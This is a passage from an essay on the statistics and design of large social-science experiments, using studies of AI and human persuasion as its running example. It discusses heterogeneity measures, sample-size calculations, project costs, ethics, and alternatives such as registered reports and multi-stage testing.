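All five analytical estimates also come from observational data, where analysts have more choices to make than in an experiment. In a rare comparison across the 45 experiments in *Competition and moral behavior*, H was about 2.0 when the organisers used each team's own analysis and about 1.9 when they analysed every experiment in the same way. The design is therefore likely to matter more than the analysis for the average effect of a randomised treatment, such as a persuasive chatbot.

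In an earlier version of their paper, Holzmeister and colleagues calculate that if researchers ignore an H of 2 and the average effect across settings is zero, a test at the 5% level gives a significant result 33% of the time. They make an exception for megastudies that look for the best treatment, because an official who will send one particular text message doesn't need to know how much the effects of other messages vary.

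They also suggest that researchers report a "heterogeneity buffer", the value of H at which a significant result would stop being significant. The buffer is about 3 for AI's 4.6-point lead over elite debaters and about 2 for the 0.43-point benefit of personalisation in the large British experiments. Both results seem robust, but the personalisation estimate had a standard error of only 0.11 points, so a τ of 0.2 points would be enough to make it non-significant. The lead over debaters would stay significant up to a τ of 2.2 points. If opinions have an SD of 25 points, the median τ in the table is 1.5 points across populations and nearly 6 points across designs. AI's lead would therefore probably hold in other populations, but the debaters could well win under a different study design.

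### Are the populations too similar?

In *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, a reply to the 2024 paper, Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and Johnson (2025) object that estimates of population heterogeneity depend on which populations researchers sample. Most many-lab studies recruited students in Western countries, and similar people may give similar results.

*Using Cognitive Variables to Explain Why Effect Sizes Differ* (Krefeld-Schwalb, Johnson and Sugerman) relies mainly on an earlier project with more than 11,000 people from ten online panels and one in-person group. It describes the project as showing large heterogeneity, with estimates of H from 1.7 to 9.6. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) cites a test of default options in 11 participant pools, probably from the same project, in which the effect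 ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9 SD.

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al*, accept that their samples were mostly Western but dispute the size of these estimates. Some of the highest values came from studies with only two samples, too few to measure heterogeneity. The critics had also left out a fifth effect because it did not come from a randomised experiment, and that effect did not vary at all. In the reanalysis, H ranged from 1.0 to 3.2. When Holzmeister and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check, as the original plan specified, the highest value was 1.7.

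Part of that last drop is an artefact of sample size, because excluding inattentive people cut the sample from 6,438 to 4,037 and H falls when samples shrink. For one effect, H fell from 3.0 to 1.6, but the smaller sample alone would have lowered it only to about 2.5. Differences in attention therefore seem to explain much of the variation between panels. Three samples from the same recruitment platform also gave very similar results, although one was limited to Americans and another to Britons.

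Whether inattention should count as a population difference depends on the claim. A psychologist studying how people weigh an argument can reasonably exclude participants who didn't read it, but a regulator who wants to know how a chatbot affects voters can't, because many voters will skim its messages too. In studies of AI persuasion, researchers could learn more by recruiting people in different ways than by adding another country on the same recruitment platform.

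### What seven studies of AI persuasion can show

In ordinary research, populations, designs and analyses all vary at once. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined 12 estimates from seven studies that compared language models with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 SD in favour of AI (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), and I² was 76%.

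I² expresses the same information as H in the form of a percentage:

I² = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

About three-quarters of the variance in the 12 estimates therefore reflects real differences, but the effects do not necessarily differ by much. The published confidence interval implies a τ of very roughly 0.1 SD and a prediction interval from about −0.2 to 0.3 SD. The 76% figure is also not unusual. Holzmeister and colleagues cite two surveys of meta-analyses in psychology with median values of 71% and 74%.

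I² is also imprecise with so few estimates. A standard approximation puts its confidence interval at about 58% to 86%. An earlier version, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), included eight studies and gave an I² of 65%.

The seven studies cannot show why the results differ, because several features changed together. The table counts the 12 estimates by model and format.

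| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 | 5 (health, politics, propaganda) | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 2 (health) | 2 (politics) |
| Claude 3.5 or 3.7 | 0 | 3 (politics, a quiz) |

Every test of the oldest models used single messages, and every test of Claude used conversations. Only GPT-4 was tested in both formats, but its messages were about health and its conversations were about politics. If the conversations did better, the reason could be the format or the topic.

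When Hölbling and his co-authors tested AI model, format and topic separately, none had a significant effect. A regression that included all three explained 82% of the variation between studies, but it estimated six coefficients from only 12 results. In an ordinary regression with 12 data points, five predictors unrelated to the outcome would explain 45% of the variation on average. After adjustment for format and topic, GPT-3 also appeared more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The researchers warn of overfitting, which occurs when a statistical model fits chance patterns in the data.

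More studies would not have solved the problem if they had tested outdated AI. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang) combined 121 experiments with 53,977 people and also found no overall difference between AI and humans, but it covered AI in roles such as virtual assistants and robot journalists. The newer models tested by Hackenburg and colleagues were more persuasive than ordinary online workers by 8.2 points. If opinions have an SD of 25 points, that is about 0.33 SD, slightly above the prediction interval from the older studies.

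### How many people an experiment needs

Researchers can calculate the required sample size before an experiment starts. For two groups of equal size, the formula is

people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 2-point difference in an outcome with a standard deviation of 25 points requires about 2,450 people per arm.

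Adjusting for a first rating that correlates at 0.8 with the last cuts the requirement to about 880 people per arm.

Testing many treatments raises the required sample size again. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons, each p-value has to be below 0.0025 to count as significant, so 3.02 replaces 1.96 in the formula. The experiment then needs about 1,680 people per arm, or about 35,000 in total for 20 treatments and a control group.

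Organisers can reduce that total by enlarging the control group. The most efficient size for the control group is the size of each treatment group multiplied by the square root of the number of treatments, here about 4.5. About 1,030 people per treatment and 4,600 in the control group would give the same precision with 25,000 people.

These numbers are enough to show which treatments work, but not to rank them. Reliably detecting a half-point difference between two particular treatments would take about 14,000 people per arm, even without a correction for multiple tests. That is 16 times as many as a 2-point difference would take, because halving the difference to be detected quadruples the required sample.

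If researchers want to know whether a general claim holds across designs, they also have to decide whether to pay for more people or more designs. The most efficient number of people per design is

√((cost of a design / cost of a person) × (4 × SD² / τ²))

Suppose each design costs $4,000 to set up and each participant costs $4 to recruit. If outcomes have an SD of 15 points after adjusting for prior opinions, and true effects have an SD (τ) of 3 points across designs, about 316 people per design gives the most precise estimate of the average effect for a given budget. With $100,000, researchers could run 19 designs of that size and estimate the average effect with a standard error of 0.8 points. If they spent the same money on one design, they could recruit 24,000 people, but the standard error for the average effect across designs would be about 3 points.

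### What large projects have cost

Field experiments cost far more per person than short surveys. When Stray and colleagues announced the ranking competition, they expected to spend about $50,000 per algorithm to recruit and pay about 1,500 people, or about $33 each. The organisers also offered $60,000 in prizes. With 1,500 people per algorithm, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD, but the average effect was 0.027 SD. With the precision the experiment achieved, reliably detecting an effect that small for a single algorithm would take about 3.5 times as many people in every group, or roughly $175,000 per algorithm at the planned price.

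Online experiments on persuasion are cheaper, unless they need skilled people. Hackenburg and colleagues paid ordinary workers £12 an hour to act as persuaders. At that rate, 20 minutes from each of 35,000 participants would cost £140,000, before the recruitment platform's fees. The debaters received £30 an hour and the professional canvassers £140. Eight hours of paid research by 56 debaters cost about £13,000. The tournament winners and debaters also received about £28,000 in total in bonuses for individual conversations.

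Megastudies spread some costs over many treatments, so the cost per treatment can be lower than in separate experiments, as Collins points out in *What we learn when we test everything*. But the organisers need the whole sum at once. A funder who could have supported 20 small projects has to rely on one outcome measure and one group of organisers.

### Delay, access and credit

Large projects also take time, and AI models may change before the results appear. The ranking competition's organisers planned to run their experiment from June to October 2024 and publish in 2025, but the experiment started nearly three months late and the paper appeared in 2026.

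Such a delay may not matter much for a ranking algorithm, but it can mean that a chatbot study describes a product nobody uses any more. Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping the comparison the same when they replace the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and compared both AI and human persuaders with the same kind of neutral conversation. A later team could test only the newest model and the neutral conversation, without hiring the human debaters again, as long as it used the same issues and recruited similar participants.

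Outside researchers also depend on companies for access. The ranking competition used a browser extension because outsiders have few ways to test a new feed on a platform. The extension could only reorder posts the platform had already selected. Each algorithm had to respond within about a tenth of a second and, for privacy reasons, could not call an outside service. Teams could therefore build a prototype with GPT-4 or Claude but had to replace those models before the real test. A platform could have tested more ambitious algorithms on its own servers, but it would also have controlled the data and could have kept an unwelcome result private.

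Companies that sell access to a chatbot have similar power, since they can change the model, withdraw it, or block prompts that ask for persuasion. Researchers can avoid this by using openly published models, but most people use commercial ones.

Dozens of teams will contribute only if they get something in return, and a place in a long list of authors may do little for a young researcher's career. The ranking competition offered money and authorship. Finalists could win money even if the organisers did not test their software, which reduced the risk of taking part. The winning teams and the judges could become co-authors. Co-authorship is fair to the judges, who worked without pay, but it gives them an interest in a striking result when they choose the treatments.

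### The ethics of persuading thousands of people

A larger sample exposes more people to whatever the experiment tests. In the British experiments on political persuasion, participants read nearly 90,000 claims that the automated fact-checker did not rate as accurate.

Researchers can have the AI argue for each side equally often so that the experiment doesn't push the whole group in one direction, but individual participants may still leave with a false belief. Telling them afterwards that the AI was trying to persuade them doesn't correct any false claims it made. A careful project would check the claims, send corrections, and measure whether participants still believed the false ones. This is harder when each person has had a different conversation, but an AI fact-checker could prepare individual corrections for human reviewers to sample.

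Consent and ethical review also affect which treatments researchers can study. The ranking organisers submitted every algorithm to an ethics board and reserved the right to reject any the board did not approve. They also told entrants that a feed must not make people want to leave the experiment, because unequal dropout rates would bias the comparison. Both rules are reasonable, but they exclude the most harmful and most annoying feeds, so the results cannot show how much damage a badly designed feed could do.

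Small experiments also raise an ethical problem. If a study is too small to answer its question, its participants have taken a risk and given their time for almost nothing.

### Cheaper alternatives

In a registered report, a journal agrees to publish a study before the results exist. This requires no extra participants and leaves researchers no reason to hide a failure. Hidden failures can distort the evidence across a whole field. Szaszi and colleagues describe a review of published studies in which nudges, small changes in how choices are presented, changed behaviour by a median of 21%. A separate analysis of every trial by the two largest American nudge units, published or not, found an average of 8%. The trials also differed in other ways, so selective publication may not explain the whole gap.

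Reviewers may take months to approve the plan for a registered report, and by then the AI model being studied may have changed. The plan could give a rule for choosing the model, such as picking the most widely used chatbot on the day data collection begins. A registered report still tests only one design, so it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from design heterogeneity.

In a prospective meta-analysis, several teams agree before they see any results to use compatible methods and combine their data. Each team can pay for its own experiment, and the teams can divide up the conditions so that no two features always change together. The 12 estimates in the AI persuasion meta-analysis would have been enough to test every combination of three models, two formats and two topics. Six estimates from conversations could then have been compared with six from single messages that used the same models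 and topics. If the results were as variable as the real ones, this comparison could reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 SD. Agreeing in advance would also prevent missing data. Hölbling and his co-authors had to exclude four studies because they could not get the necessary statistics.

Multi-stage testing needs fewer participants because it drops weak treatments early. Suppose researchers first test 20 treatments on 400 people each, without a control group because they only want to rank the treatments. They then test the best five against a control group on new people, with about 1,310 per arm. The two stages need about 16,000 people, less than half of the original 35,000. If only one treatment works, with a 2-point effect, it has about a 97% chance of reaching the second stage. But if ten treatments work equally well, at least five will be dropped after the first stage.

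Hackenburg and colleagues used this approach in their persuasion tournament, which needed 9,475 conversations. Each finalist had about 13 conversations, so giving all 1,154 entrants that many would have taken about 15,000. The researchers then measured the winners' persuasiveness in new conversations, which avoided the winner's curse.

The cheapest way to measure some of the design heterogeneity is for one team to vary its materials. In the contest between AI and humans, AI's lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across ten issues. Some of that range is due to chance, but a team testing only one issue could have reported a lead three times as large as a team testing another. If the true effect varies across issues with an SD of 3 points, a study of one issue estimates the average effect across issues with a standard error of at least 3 points. Spreading the same participants over 100 issues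 reduces that minimum to 0.3 points at almost no extra cost, especially if a language model helps write the materials. But the same team still chooses the task, the outcome measure and the kind of conversation, so this doesn't measure how results vary with those choices.

### The choices that stay with the organisers

None of the designs fully removes researcher degrees of freedom. Some choices move from the individual teams to the organisers, and a mistake by the organisers affects every result. *How to Design and Conduct a Megastudy* (Voelkel, Chu and colleagues, 2024) identifies five critical decisions that organisers face. The table lists the main choices in each design and a possible way to limit them.

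| Design | Choices left with the organisers | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Many-lab study | Which effect to test, the protocol, which laboratories to admit | Ask supporters and critics of the effect to approve the protocol |
| Megastudy | Which treatments to include, the outcomes, whether to pool the treatments | Choose some of the eligible entries by lottery |
| Many-design study | The wording of the hypothesis, limits on length and setting, which designs to reject | Publish the rejected designs and the reasons |
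| Many-analyst study | The dataset, the question, which analyses count as valid | Report the results with and without the rejected analyses |
| One team with many stimuli | Almost everything except the individual stimuli | Draw the stimuli at random from a public list |

Preregistering these choices doesn't make them representative. The competition project allowed only online experiments of up to 15 minutes, so its estimate of design heterogeneity leaves out longer experiments and those in laboratories or workplaces. A similar project on trust in AI could measure precisely how much results vary among short online tasks and still reveal little about how much a doctor trusts a system after using it for a year.
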